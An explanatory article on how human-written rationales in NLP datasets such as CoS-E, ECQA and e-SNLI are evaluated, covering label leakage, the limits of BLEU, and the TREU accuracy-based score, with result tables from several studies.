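# Measuring whether human-written explanations improve a model's task performance, and how that differs from judging explanation quality

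## Human-written explanations and three ways to judge them

Researchers who build machine learning datasets sometimes ask the people who label the data to write a sentence or two on why each label is right. These texts are called explanations or rationales. One way to evaluate them is to give them to a language model together with the questions and see whether it gets more answers right. Another is to ask people whether the explanations are good, which can give different results.

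One question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is "What island country is ferret popular?" The options are own home, North Carolina, Great Britain, hutch and outdoors. The label, the answer the dataset records as correct, is Great Britain. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) presents two human explanations of this label, from two different datasets. One reads, in full and with its original spelling, "great britain is the ferret populer". This explanation is vacuous because it only puts the answer into the question. The other is several sentences long and includes the facts that Great Britain is an island country where people keep ferrets as pets, that North Carolina is a state, and that a hutch is a type of cage.

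### Three questions about the same text

The *task benefit* of explanations is the change in a model's accuracy against the correct labels when the model receives the explanations. The bare restatement may have as much task benefit as the longer text because both contain the words "Great Britain". A model can choose the option that appears in the explanation without using any information about ferrets or islands. This is called label leakage, and it can raise accuracy even when the explanation gives no reason for the answer.

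*Perceived quality* is how good people judge an explanation to be, and it depends on what researchers ask them. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers an input, a label and an explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. Sun and colleagues asked workers which of two explanations they would pick for someone without the necessary background knowledge, such as a child or a foreigner. In a separate study, they asked directly which texts supplied such knowledge. An explanation can pass the first test and fail the others. For example, "great britain is the ferret populer" arguably supports its label but teaches nobody anything. The related term *plausibility* means how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it describes a model's reasoning.

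*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which a particular model reached its output. Suppose a model picks Great Britain only because "island country" often appeared near that name in its training text. The longer explanation may be true, convincing and even helpful to the model's accuracy, but it is unfaithful because ferrets played no part in the model's original choice. The person who wrote it was not trying to describe a model either. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), who collected the shorter explanation's dataset in *Explain Yourself!*, did ask their workers "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", but the answer the workers saw was the correct one from the dataset, not a model's prediction. Such an explanation may not even record how its writer would have solved the question, because the writer already had the answer.

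A model that writes its own explanations has the same problem. Narang and colleagues trained such a model and warn that it could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

### Training a model and counting its right answers

To measure task benefit, researchers usually take a language model pretrained on a large body of text and *fine-tune* it, which means they train it further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its internal numbers to make the right label a more probable output. They then run the model on a *test set* of examples that were not used in training. The model's *accuracy* is the share of these examples it gets right. On questions with five options, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 20%.

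Most projects also set aside a validation set for comparing versions of a model before the final test. The test questions in CoS-E, the dataset of Rajani and colleagues, have no human explanations, so researchers report CoS-E results on the validation set instead. Narang and colleagues also used validation accuracy to choose which version of their model to keep, so their CoS-E accuracy may be slightly too high.

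The models in most of these studies are T5 and BART, two *text-to-text* models from 2019, which take in a string of text and produce another. Given a film review with the prefix "sentiment:", for example, T5 learns to write the word "negative", whereas an older kind of classifier assigns a probability to each of several numbered classes. Both models are small by current standards (the Base version of T5 has about 220 million adjustable numbers, or parameters), but their format suits these studies well because an explanation can be added to the input without changing the model's design. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) uses this format to put quite different tasks into one multiple-choice layout, with the explanation following the word "because".

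### Where the explanations come from

Early collections of explanations were partly meant to stop models from getting labels right for bad reasons. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier work had shown that a model could reach 67% accuracy on the Stanford dataset for this task, SNLI, without seeing the premise, because words such as "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, and another of the same kind to write explanations from it. On 100 test examples checked by hand, the first got 66 labels right, while the second wrote only about 7 correct explanations. At least for that kind of model, explanations were much harder than labels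 to get right without the premise. The team also wanted explanations that ordinary users could read and that annotators could write without learning a formal language.

Rajani and colleagues focused on a different gap, the knowledge that commonsense questions often require but do not contain, and that a person can write down. They trained a language model on the human explanations to write new ones, then passed these to a second model that chose the answer.

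Both teams hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the correct label. For e-SNLI, workers first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. Given a premise in which an adult holds a stick and a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed, one worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers filtered out explanations that followed templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" and had workers redo 11% of the explanations. In a hand-graded sample of 1,000, the error rate was 9.62% overall and nearly 20% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and workers tended to copy it out as a statement.

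CoS-E had one annotator per question and lighter checks. An explanation needed at least four words and could not be just a fragment of the question or the options. Many nonsensical explanations passed these checks. Narang and colleagues found a question about what a girl thought boys had (answer: cooties) with the explanation "american horror comedy film directed". Sun and colleagues found that 119 of the 1,221 validation questions in version 1.11 had the explanation "Rivers flow trough valleys.", which they suspect was a default placeholder. Version 1.0 of CoS-E covers questions with three options, and version 1.11 covers a harder release with five.

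ECQA (Aggarwal et al., 2021) covers the same five-option questions more carefully. Its annotators explained separately why each option is right or wrong, and the project then combined these sentences into one text. The longer ferret explanation comes from ECQA.

*SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes ComVE, a competition dataset in which the task is to say which of two similar sentences goes against common sense, for example "John put a turkey into a fridge" and "John put an elephant into the fridge". In the first step, one worker wrote both sentences and a reason why the bad one makes no sense. Two other workers then each added another reason, with instructions not to write it by simply adding "not" to the sentence. The organisers accepted only around 30% of the instances submitted in the first step.

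Each question in QuaRTz asks for a comparison, such as whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and comes with a general rule, here that denser substances weigh more for the same volume. These rules were not originally explanations, but Sun and colleagues treat them as explanations because they help a reader derive the answer without stating it. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer.

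The table gives each dataset's size and the average length of its explanations in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Most of the figures come from Yao and colleagues, but the QuaRTz sizes come from Sun and colleagues and the ComVE sizes from Wang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average explanation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0 | Commonsense questions, three options | 7,610 training, 950 validation | 16.1 |
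| CoS-E v1.11 | Commonsense questions, five options | 9,741 training, 1,221 validation | 9.0 |
| ECQA | Commonsense questions, five options | 7,598 training, 1,098 validation, 2,194 test | 63.6 |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference, three labels | 549,367 training, 9,842 validation, 9,824 test | 16.0 |
| ComVE | Which of two sentences defies common sense | 10,000 training, 997 validation, 1,000 test | 10.3 |
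| QuaRTz | Comparisons between quantities, two options | 2,695 training, 783 test | – |
| StrategyQA | Yes/no questions with unstated steps | – | – |

ECQA explanations are about seven times as long as CoS-E v1.11 explanations for the same kind of question, so any comparison between the two partly reflects how much text the model gets. Sun and colleagues list ECQA with the CoS-E split of 9,741 training and 1,221 test questions, which differs from the split Yao and colleagues use, so the two papers' ECQA accuracies come from different sets of questions.

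### Why word overlap cannot judge an explanation

There is a cheaper way to score explanations, and it was common when these datasets appeared: compare a new explanation with the human one and count the words they share. BLEU, a score from machine translation, works like this. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of runs in the new text that also occur in the reference text. With p₁ to p₄ for these four shares, and BP for a penalty on texts shorter than the reference,

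BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

usually multiplied by 100. ROUGE, which comes from research on automatic summaries, also relies on overlap with a reference.

Wang and colleagues give three correct reasons why John cannot put an elephant into the fridge, and these show the problem with scoring explanations by word overlap. If the reference is "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge", a second worker's reason, "A fridge is much smaller than an elephant", means the same thing. Seven of its eight words and three of its seven word pairs occur in the reference, but none of its three-word runs do, so p₃ is zero and so is the whole product. (In practice researchers pool the counts over many examples or smooth them, so exact zeros are rare.) The third correct reason is that most fridges aren't large enough to contain an elephant, and it shares only two of its eleven words with the reference.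 One of the dataset's deliberately wrong reasons, "An elephant cannot eat a fridge", shares four of its six words with the reference.

Using several references per example reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. In the ComVE competition, systems had to write their own reason why a sentence was nonsensical, and each output was compared with three human-written reasons. One team found that copying the nonsensical sentence as the explanation earned a BLEU score of 17.23, enough for fourth place among 17 entries. Human raters gave the entry with the highest BLEU score (22.4) a 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 3. The entry they rated highest, at 2.10, came eighth on BLEU.

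Because e-SNLI has three human explanations for each test example, Camburu and colleagues could compute a BLEU score for one human explanation against the other two. It was 22.51, and their model's explanations scored nearly the same, 22.40. Yet when they read the model's explanations for 80 examples it had labelled correctly, only 34.68% were right. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human evaluation from then on. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that other researchers who evaluate on e-SNLI also compare explanations by hand, checking their system's output against 50 to 100 randomly chosen explanations from the dataset.

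All of this assumes that the human text is a good standard, which is doubtful for CoS-E. Narang and colleagues wrote their own explanations for some of its questions and scored them against the originals. Their explanations got a BLEU score of 0.51 out of 100, while their largest model, trained on CoS-E, got 5.17. The model probably scored higher because it had learned the quirks of a noisy dataset, which is roughly the reason they give.

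A measure that treats the human explanation as correct by definition also cannot show whether that explanation is bad. Yao and colleagues start from this objection and propose judging human explanations by how much they help a model predict the label. Their score, TREU, is based on changes in accuracy. They caution that a higher score "may not necessarily reflect a higher quality perceived by humans".

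## Deciding when the model sees the explanation

Before researchers can compute a change in accuracy, they have to decide when the model sees the explanation. With the ferret question, they can put a human explanation next to the question and have the model choose an option. They can use explanations only while training the model on other questions, then test it on the ferret question alone. Or they can train the model to write its own explanation along with the answer. People describe each of these as a test of whether explanations help, but the resulting changes in accuracy measure different things.

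| Role of the explanation | Accuracy difference | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input when the model answers | Accuracy on questions with explanations, minus accuracy on the same questions alone | Does the text contain something this model can use to pick the right label? |
| Extra information during training only | Accuracy on bare questions after training with explanations, minus accuracy after training on labels alone | Is it worth paying annotators to explain the training data? |
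| Text the model must produce | Accuracy of a model that writes a label and an explanation, minus accuracy of a model that writes only the label | How much accuracy does a model gain or lose by writing explanations? |

Yao and colleagues compared models that read human explanations with models trained to write them, using the same questions. For each dataset, they trained three T5-base models: one on questions and labels alone, one that also received the explanation as input in training and testing, and one that had to output an explanation as well as a label. On CoS-E v1.0, the model without explanations got 69.5% right, the model that read them 87.8%, and the model that wrote them 64.6%. On ECQA, the figures were 57.2%, 98.9% and 51.3%. The same ECQA explanations therefore raised accuracy by 42 percentage points when the model read them and lowered it by six when the model had to write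 them. Yao and colleagues had expected writing to lower accuracy, because it makes the task more complicated and the model does not explicitly use the explanation to predict the label.

The T5 models needed little training to benefit from explanations. In further runs, averaged over three random seeds, a model trained on only 10% of the CoS-E data reached 87.3% with explanations, compared with 90.2% for a model trained on all of it. Yao and colleagues infer that training does not teach the model the knowledge in the explanations. Most of the benefit seems to come from the explanation given with each question at test time.

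### The human work behind a test-time explanation

The 98.9% accuracy on ECQA doesn't mean the benchmark is solved, because people who already had the answers wrote an explanation for every test question. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, warn that it is easy to mistake this human labelling work for an improvement in the model. They note that label leakage is common in free-text explanations for question answering and natural language inference. A system built this way would need someone to explain each new question before it could answer, and that person could supply the label with less effort.

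The warning matters less when a person is already working with the system. Someone correcting a program that outlines objects in photographs, for example, can type a sentence of feedback with little extra effort. It also matters less when the aim is to judge the explanations, as with Yao and colleagues' TREU score, and nobody plans to deploy the model. But reporting a large gain of this kind as progress on commonsense reasoning would be a mistake.

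### Inputs, targets and priors

Hase and Bansal sort the uses of explanations by where they enter the mathematics of training. Write X for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the model's parameters. Training looks for the parameters that are most probable given the data, and by Bayes' rule

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) × p(θ).

The first factor on the right measures how well a set of parameters predicts the labels from the inputs. The second, called the prior, measures how probable those parameters were before the data came in.

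As an *input*, an explanation joins X, so the model predicts the label from the question and the explanation together. As a *target*, it joins Y, so the model has to predict it along with the label. As a *prior*, it changes p(θ), which favours some models over others. For example, researchers can penalise a model during training for giving little weight to words a person has highlighted. Targets and priors are used only during training, so the finished model can answer without human help, but a model that takes explanations as input still needs a source of them at test time.

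In principle, a piece of information can have the same effect on a model when used in different roles, such as a target or a prior. Hase and Bansal's simplest example is a model that fits a straight line through the origin. A teacher who wants the model to learn a particular slope can either add one invented data point as a target or adjust the prior, and the fitted line is the same. Hase and Bansal caution that the argument would need much more work to cover language models.

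Hase and Bansal list four projects up to 2021 that trained models to generate free-text explanations, including those of Camburu and colleagues and Narang and colleagues. None of the four improved task performance. Hase and Bansal call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model can learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting its task performance.

### Explanations written for other examples

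Hase and Bansal preferred inputs, but they wanted to avoid collecting explanations at test time. Their solution is retrieval: for each new example, the system searches the explanations that people wrote for the training data and gives the most relevant ones to the model. If x is the new input, y a possible label and e a retrieved explanation, the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) × p(e | x),

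where the sum runs over the few explanations that the search ranks highest. Each explanation contributes a prediction, which the system weights by how relevant the explanation appears to be. The system never retrieves an example's own explanation, even in training, because it would not have one at test time. (They also let it group several explanations into one input, in which case the sum runs over groups.)

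They first tried this on an artificial task where they controlled what the explanations contained. Each example is a row of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one particular number occurs more often than another. One row begins 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The explanation for rows that start with 962 is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which lists two pairs of numbers after the 962. The 1 in the row's second position means that the first pair, 80 and 40, determines the label and the second pair is irrelevant. This row contains two 80s and one 40, so its label is 1. There were 500 starting numbers with ten training rows for each, so a model could in theory memorise all the rules without explanations.

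Without explanations, the model, a RoBERTa classifier from 2019, stayed below 65% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. With retrieved explanations it exceeded 95%, and in the best conditions 98%. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 50,000 rows without explanations raised accuracy only to 87.1%. In this setting, adding explanations improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in ordinary training data.

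When Hase and Bansal gave the model just the pair of numbers it had to count, accuracy was only about 75%, even though a person would find this clearer than two pairs and a code. The model receives the pair as two more numbers at the end of a row, without the meaning "count these" that a person would see in them. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its writer would.

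They then ran the method on three existing datasets: e-SNLI, TACRED and a dataset from the 2010 SemEval competition (unrelated to ComVE, which is from the 2020 competition). In the last two, the task is to identify the relation between two marked phrases in a sentence, such as a person and a spouse. The table shows accuracy with the full training sets. The last column gives the change and the margin of its 95% confidence interval.

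| Dataset | Explanations available | Without retrieval | With retrieved explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 203 | 76.94% | 76.91% | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 169 | 88.29% | 88.59% | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, and there were no significant gains with smaller training sets either. By contrast, doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without any explanations, raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.28 points.

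From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal draw six conditions for success and suggest that the real datasets fail at least one. The most general condition is that the model must be able to infer something relevant from the input and explanation together that it infers less well from the input alone. A large language model may already have the knowledge that an explanation would add. The remaining conditions concern retrieval:

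- Some easily computed feature has to link a new example to old explanations. When the researchers removed the starting number from each row, accuracy with retrieval fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
- An explanation for one example has to be relevant to others.
- The classifier needs a way of interpreting explanations that it already has or can learn from the data.
- The classifier has to be reasonably good before training of the search component starts. Training both from the beginning failed.
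- The search component has to be reasonably good before training of the classifier starts. It worked with a version of RoBERTa designed for comparing sentences, but not with the ordinary version.

They do not establish which condition fails on which dataset. SemEval and TACRED may have too few explanations (203 and 169) for tasks with 19 and 42 possible labels. e-SNLI has plenty, but their relevance to other examples is a likely problem. One explanation, "Not all babies are blonde", settles whether the baby in one sentence must be blonde but is little help with a sentence about a man on a stage. The negative result also doesn't show that an e-SNLI explanation is a poor guide to its own example. When Yao and colleagues gave T5 each example's own explanation, accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 90.7% to 98.1%.

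### Explanations in training only

One way to test whether a model learns something lasting from explanations is to include them in its training inputs but not its test inputs. Yao and colleagues did this with human explanations, and the models did worse than models trained without any. On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy on questions without explanations was 63.4%, against 67.9% for the model trained without them. On ECQA, it was 36.0% against 56.6%. More training with explanations didn't help on ECQA, where a model trained on a tenth of the data scored 39.3% on the same test. The model probably learns to look for the answer in the explanation, which is missing from the test. Because the training and test inputs have different forms, the result doesn't show that a model can't learn from the explanations.

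Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid this mismatch by never putting the explanation in the input. In their design, a teacher labels examples and explains the labels, and a student model learns from the teacher. The teacher may be a person or another model. Two copies of the student train on the same labelled examples, one with explanations and one without. Both then label new examples from the input alone. If f_T(x) is the teacher's label for an input x and f_S(x) the student's, the student's score is

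A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}],

which is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher agree. (The term in square brackets is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise, and E_x takes the average.) The value of the explanations is the difference between the two copies:

A(student trained with explanations, f_T) − A(student trained without, f_T).

The score measures agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. When the teacher is a model, the score therefore measures simulatability. Human teachers' labels are the dataset's correct labels, so with them the score is an ordinary difference in accuracy.

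Pruthi and colleagues tested only highlights and links between phrases, not free-text explanations. For film reviews, people had marked the passages that would encourage or discourage a viewer. One method used these marks as a prior in Hase and Bansal's sense, penalizing the student in training when its attention (the weights it puts on different words) departed from the marked passages. The other used them as a target, so the student had to predict which words people had marked as well as whether the review was positive.

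With 600 training reviews, the student got 75.5% right without explanations, 81.5% with the attention penalty and 75.2% when it predicted the human highlights. The same highlights added six points with one training method and nothing with the other, so a null result from one method is weak evidence that explanations are useless. With 1,200 reviews, the figures were 81.1%, 84.0% and 82.5%, and the benefit of the attention penalty was about half as large. To check that the score responded to quality, the team removed highlights at random, and the student's performance fell as they removed more (a correlation of −0.72).

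They found a similar pattern in question answering, where the human explanations linked phrases in a question to phrases in a passage that refer to the same thing. With 500 training questions, the student's F1 score (which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one) was 28.9 without explanations and 37.3 with a penalty that encouraged attention between the linked phrases. With 2,500 questions, the gain shrank from 8.4 points to 5. Anyone who runs this kind of test therefore needs to try several amounts of training data, because explanations can be a cheap substitute for a few hundred more labels and still make little difference to a large project.

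The design's main attraction is that it is hard to cheat. Pruthi and colleagues made worthless explanations by marking the first tenth of a review's words when the teacher model's label was positive, and the next tenth when it was negative. A student with access to these marks at test time could read off every label. The marks didn't help when they were available only during training. A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews with the attention penalty agreed with the teacher 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% without explanations.

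However, the protection is not complete. A smaller and older type of network, trained on 4,000 reviews to predict the marks, scored 77.4% with the worthless explanations and 75.8% with random ones, against 71.1% with none. With 8,000 reviews, these gains shrank to about one point. An extra training task can evidently help a weak student a little even when the explanations contain no reasons.

Other attempts to train on human highlights have had mixed results. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, but also work in which highlights did not reliably help on texts from a new domain. Free text is harder to use in this way because a sentence such as "ferrets are popular pets in Great Britain" does not show which words of the question the student should attend to. Pruthi and colleagues leave the comparison between free text and highlights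 to future work, and note that a fair comparison would need explanations with similar amounts of information.

### Training a model to write explanations

Researchers can also use free-text explanations as training targets, as Yao and colleagues did with T5. This became common once large language models could write training explanations cheaply. Most of the recent evidence is about these model-written explanations, so it applies only indirectly to human-written ones.

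Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5 work through questions from 18 datasets step by step and kept only the texts that ended in the correct answer. For each dataset, they trained one copy of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to write the explanation and then the answer, and another to write only the answer. Writing explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets but raised it by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets. Explanations tended to help more on tasks where the answer-only model did poorly. On one of the easier tasks, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points, or by 4.7 after a search for better training settings.

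To find out why explanations lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless placeholders of the same length on three datasets. Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training, so the drop came from the explanations' content, not their length. The team also read 100 cases that the answer-only model got right and the model trained with explanations got wrong. The explanation was illogical or off topic in 75 of them and only repeated the question in another 23.

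Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tried several ways of combining labels and explanations. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. They showed a commercial model each training example with its correct label and had the model write an explanation. They then trained Qwen1.5 models of different sizes. The table gives average scores over five tasks for models with 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

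| What the model learned to write | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Explanation, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then explanation | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label or explanation, as separate examples | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Label or explanation, with equal weight for each | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method consistently beat training on labels alone. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how training counts errors. Training usually minimizes the average error over every token the model has to write. If the label is one token and the explanation has 63, roughly the average in ECQA, the label counts for only 1/64 of that average. The last method averages the errors on labels and on explanations separately and then adds the two averages, so a longer explanation doesn't reduce the label's weight. The same imbalance may have contributed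 to the drops in performance that Yao and colleagues found with human explanations, though nobody has tested this on their data.

The balanced method's advantage was 3.6 points for the smallest model but under half a point for the two larger ones. It was sometimes larger on tasks the researchers left out of training. On reading comprehension, for instance, the smallest model scored 39.4 with explanations and 28.2 with labels alone. The 7B model's scores were again close, at 81.4 and 80.8.

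Writing the explanation first also worsened predictions in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to predict from medical records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. The paper measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen future patient above a randomly chosen control (0.5 is guessing). Averaged over many training settings, models that wrote only the label scored 0.734, and models that first wrote a free-text explanation scored 0.604. Again, the training explanations came from a language model that had the correct label. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly.

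Much of the difference came from the order of the output. In a separate comparison, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.771 with labels alone, 0.676 with the explanation first, and 0.788 with the label first and the same explanation after it. Su and colleagues suggest that the problem is hindsight. In training, the label follows an explanation written with knowledge of the right answer, but at test time it follows one that the model wrote without the answer, which may be wrong and mislead the prediction. The people who wrote the explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI had also seen the label, so human explanations could cause the same problem. Putting the label first does not always solve the problem, though, since it still did worse than label-only training in experiments by Shi and colleagues.

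(Su and colleagues also found that similar explanations helped when they appeared in the prompt, as part of five worked examples. The prompts they compared these with had no worked examples at all, so the examples themselves may account for the gain.)

Some recent results are positive. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, using ratings and explanations from other language models. Adding explanations to the training target reduced the error on ratings in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating task. Adding words drawn at random from the explanations also reduced the error in most cases, so at least part of the improvement came from something other than the reasons in the explanations. Real explanations helped more than these jumbled words, and random words from a dictionary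 gave little or no benefit. The team suggests that the jumbled text works as a kind of noise that stops the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

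## Computing the score from models trained with and without explanations

TREU, the score that Yao and colleagues propose, treats explanations as extra input. Computing it for a dataset requires human explanations for both the training and test questions. Researchers fine-tune two copies of the same language model. The *no-explanation model* learns from questions and labels alone, while the *explanation-trained model* also receives the explanation with every training question. Researchers then test the models and add two differences in accuracy.

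### Putting every task into one format

Yao and colleagues use the same multiple-choice layout for every task, and the model has to write out the correct option. They do this because if each task had its own input format, differences between datasets might come from the formats as well as the explanations.

In their format, "explain:" comes before the question, and "choice-1:", "choice-2:" and so on come before the options. When the model also gets an explanation, a separator marker follows the last option, then "because" and the explanation. The input for the ferret question starts with "explain: What island country is ferret popular?" and, with the CoS-E explanation, ends with "because great britain is the ferret populer". For e-SNLI, the question is always how the premise and hypothesis are related, and the options are entailment, neutral and contradiction. For ComVE, the question is which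 sentence is against common sense.

The tasks share a format but differ in difficulty. A model that guesses gets half of the ComVE questions right but only a fifth of the ECQA questions. Yao and colleagues also went through the training data 12 times for most datasets but only twice for e-SNLI, which has more than 50 times as many examples as any of the others. But within each dataset, the models trained with and without explanations have the same settings, so the explanation is the only planned difference between them.

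### Four accuracies and a formula

Testing each model with and without explanations gives four accuracies. In the codes below, the first letter stands for training and the second for testing, with N for no explanations and E for explanations.

| | Test on questions alone | Test on questions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No-explanation model | NN (in TREU, subtracted twice) | NE (in TREU) |
| Explanation-trained model | EN (not in TREU) | EE (in TREU) |

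The formula is

TREU = (EE − NN) + (NE − NN).

The *train-and-test change*, EE − NN, is the accuracy of a model trained and tested with explanations minus the accuracy of a model trained and tested without them. The *test-only change*, NE − NN, is how much the accuracy of the model trained without explanations changes when its test inputs include them.

Earlier researchers often used the test-only change alone. Yao and colleagues call it the simulatability score, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's own outputs, whereas the test-only change counts correct labels. Yao and colleagues object to using it alone because a model may need some training with explanations before it can benefit from them. They keep it in the sum because they expect a pretrained model to understand added text to some extent even without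 that training.

Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so each change lies between −1 and 1 and TREU lies between −2 and 2. In practice, the range is much narrower. TREU can reach 2 only if the no-explanation model gets every question wrong. T5 without explanations already has an accuracy of 0.88 on ComVE, so each change can be at most 0.12 and TREU at most 0.24.

The formula is equivalent to EE + NE − 2 × NN, so any error in measuring the no-explanation model's accuracy counts double.

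### ECQA and e-SNLI worked through

On ECQA, T5's accuracy was 0.572 without explanations, 0.989 with explanations in training and testing, and 0.746 with explanations only at the test:

TREU = (0.989 − 0.572) + (0.746 − 0.572) = 0.417 + 0.174 = 0.591.

Both changes are increases in accuracy. Adding the ECQA explanations to T5's input raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, even without training it on explanations.

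On e-SNLI, the same calculation gives

TREU = (0.981 − 0.907) + (0.676 − 0.907) = 0.074 − 0.231 = −0.157.

Training with e-SNLI explanations improved the model's performance, even though the score is −0.157. The model trained with explanations got 1.9% of the questions wrong, compared with 9.3% for the model trained without them. The score is negative because the second model's error rate rose from 9.3% to 32.4% when it was shown explanations for the first time. The sum is of little use to a team that plans to train a model with explanations, which needs the first result, or to a team that wants to add explanations to the input of an existing model, which needs the second.

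Yao and colleagues similarly note that a negative TREU doesn't necessarily mean the explanations are unhelpful, only that accuracy fell in at least one of the two comparisons. They suggest looking at each comparison separately. A positive score can also include a loss. T5's score of 0.133 on CoS-E v1.0, for example, combines a gain of 0.183 with a loss of 0.050. Reports of TREU should therefore include both changes, and preferably the accuracies too.

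There is also no obvious reason to weight the two changes equally, and Yao and colleagues don't give one. If the test-only change counted for less than about a third as much as the train-and-test change, T5's score on e-SNLI would be positive.

### Results for five datasets

The table gives the results for T5-base and BART-base. Each number is a proportion, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Model and dataset | NN | NE | EE | Train-and-test change | Test-only change | TREU |
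|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, ECQA | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.989 | +0.417 | +0.174 | 0.591 |
| T5, CoS-E v1.11 | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.803 | +0.195 | +0.002 | 0.197 |
| T5, CoS-E v1.0 | 0.695 | 0.645 | 0.878 | +0.183 | −0.050 | 0.133 |
| T5, e-SNLI | 0.907 | 0.676 | 0.981 | +0.074 | −0.231 | −0.157 |
| T5, ComVE | 0.880 | 0.527 | 0.949 | +0.069 | −0.353 | −0.284 |
| BART, ECQA | 0.428 | 0.438 | 0.901 | +0.473 | +0.010 | 0.483 |
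| BART, CoS-E v1.11 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.700 | +0.257 | +0.006 | 0.263 |
| BART, CoS-E v1.0 | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.790 | +0.278 | −0.026 | 0.252 |
| BART, e-SNLI | 0.888 | 0.658 | 0.978 | +0.090 | −0.230 | −0.140 |
| BART, ComVE | 0.812 | 0.596 | 0.864 | +0.052 | −0.216 | −0.164 |

Adding explanations in both training and testing improves performance in all ten cases, including CoS-E v1.11, where about one in ten validation questions has the same explanation about rivers and valleys. Yao and colleagues conclude that explanations can help a model even when people have criticised them as noisy.

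The test-only change varies much more. T5 gained 17 points from ECQA explanations without training on them, while BART gained one point from the same texts, so this number depends heavily on the evaluation model. On ComVE, explanations lowered T5's accuracy from 88% to 52.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between the two sentences.

### How the amount of training data affects the score

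The runs on a tenth of the CoS-E data are part of a larger experiment in which Yao and colleagues trained T5 on 10% to 100% of CoS-E v1.0 and ECQA, in steps of 10%. At each size they trained three models without explanations and three with explanations, using different random seeds, for a total of 60 models per dataset. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, here including which examples go into the smaller training sets.) They then tested every model with and without explanations.

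The table shows the averages of the three runs at three of the ten sizes. The last column is the TREU score calculated from these averages.

| Dataset and share of training data | NN | NE | EN | EE | TREU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.0, 10% | 0.572 | 0.557 | 0.594 | 0.873 | 0.286 |
| CoS-E v1.0, 50% | 0.665 | 0.628 | 0.639 | 0.901 | 0.199 |
| CoS-E v1.0, 100% | 0.679 | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.902 | 0.208 |
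| ECQA, 10% | 0.478 | 0.675 | 0.393 | 0.980 | 0.699 |
| ECQA, 50% | 0.551 | 0.693 | 0.373 | 0.988 | 0.579 |
| ECQA, 100% | 0.566 | 0.684 | 0.360 | 0.988 | 0.540 |

(The paper prints 0.545 for the second accuracy in the first row, but the three runs, 0.586, 0.561 and 0.525, average 0.557.)

On both CoS-E and ECQA, TREU is lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it. The explanations are equally good at every size, and the accuracy of the model trained with them hardly changes. But the model trained without explanations gains about 11 points on CoS-E and 9 on ECQA from the extra data, which reduces the improvement from adding explanations. TREU therefore depends on the model and the amount of training as well as the explanations. This makes e-SNLI's score hard to compare with those of the other datasets, which have far fewer training examples.

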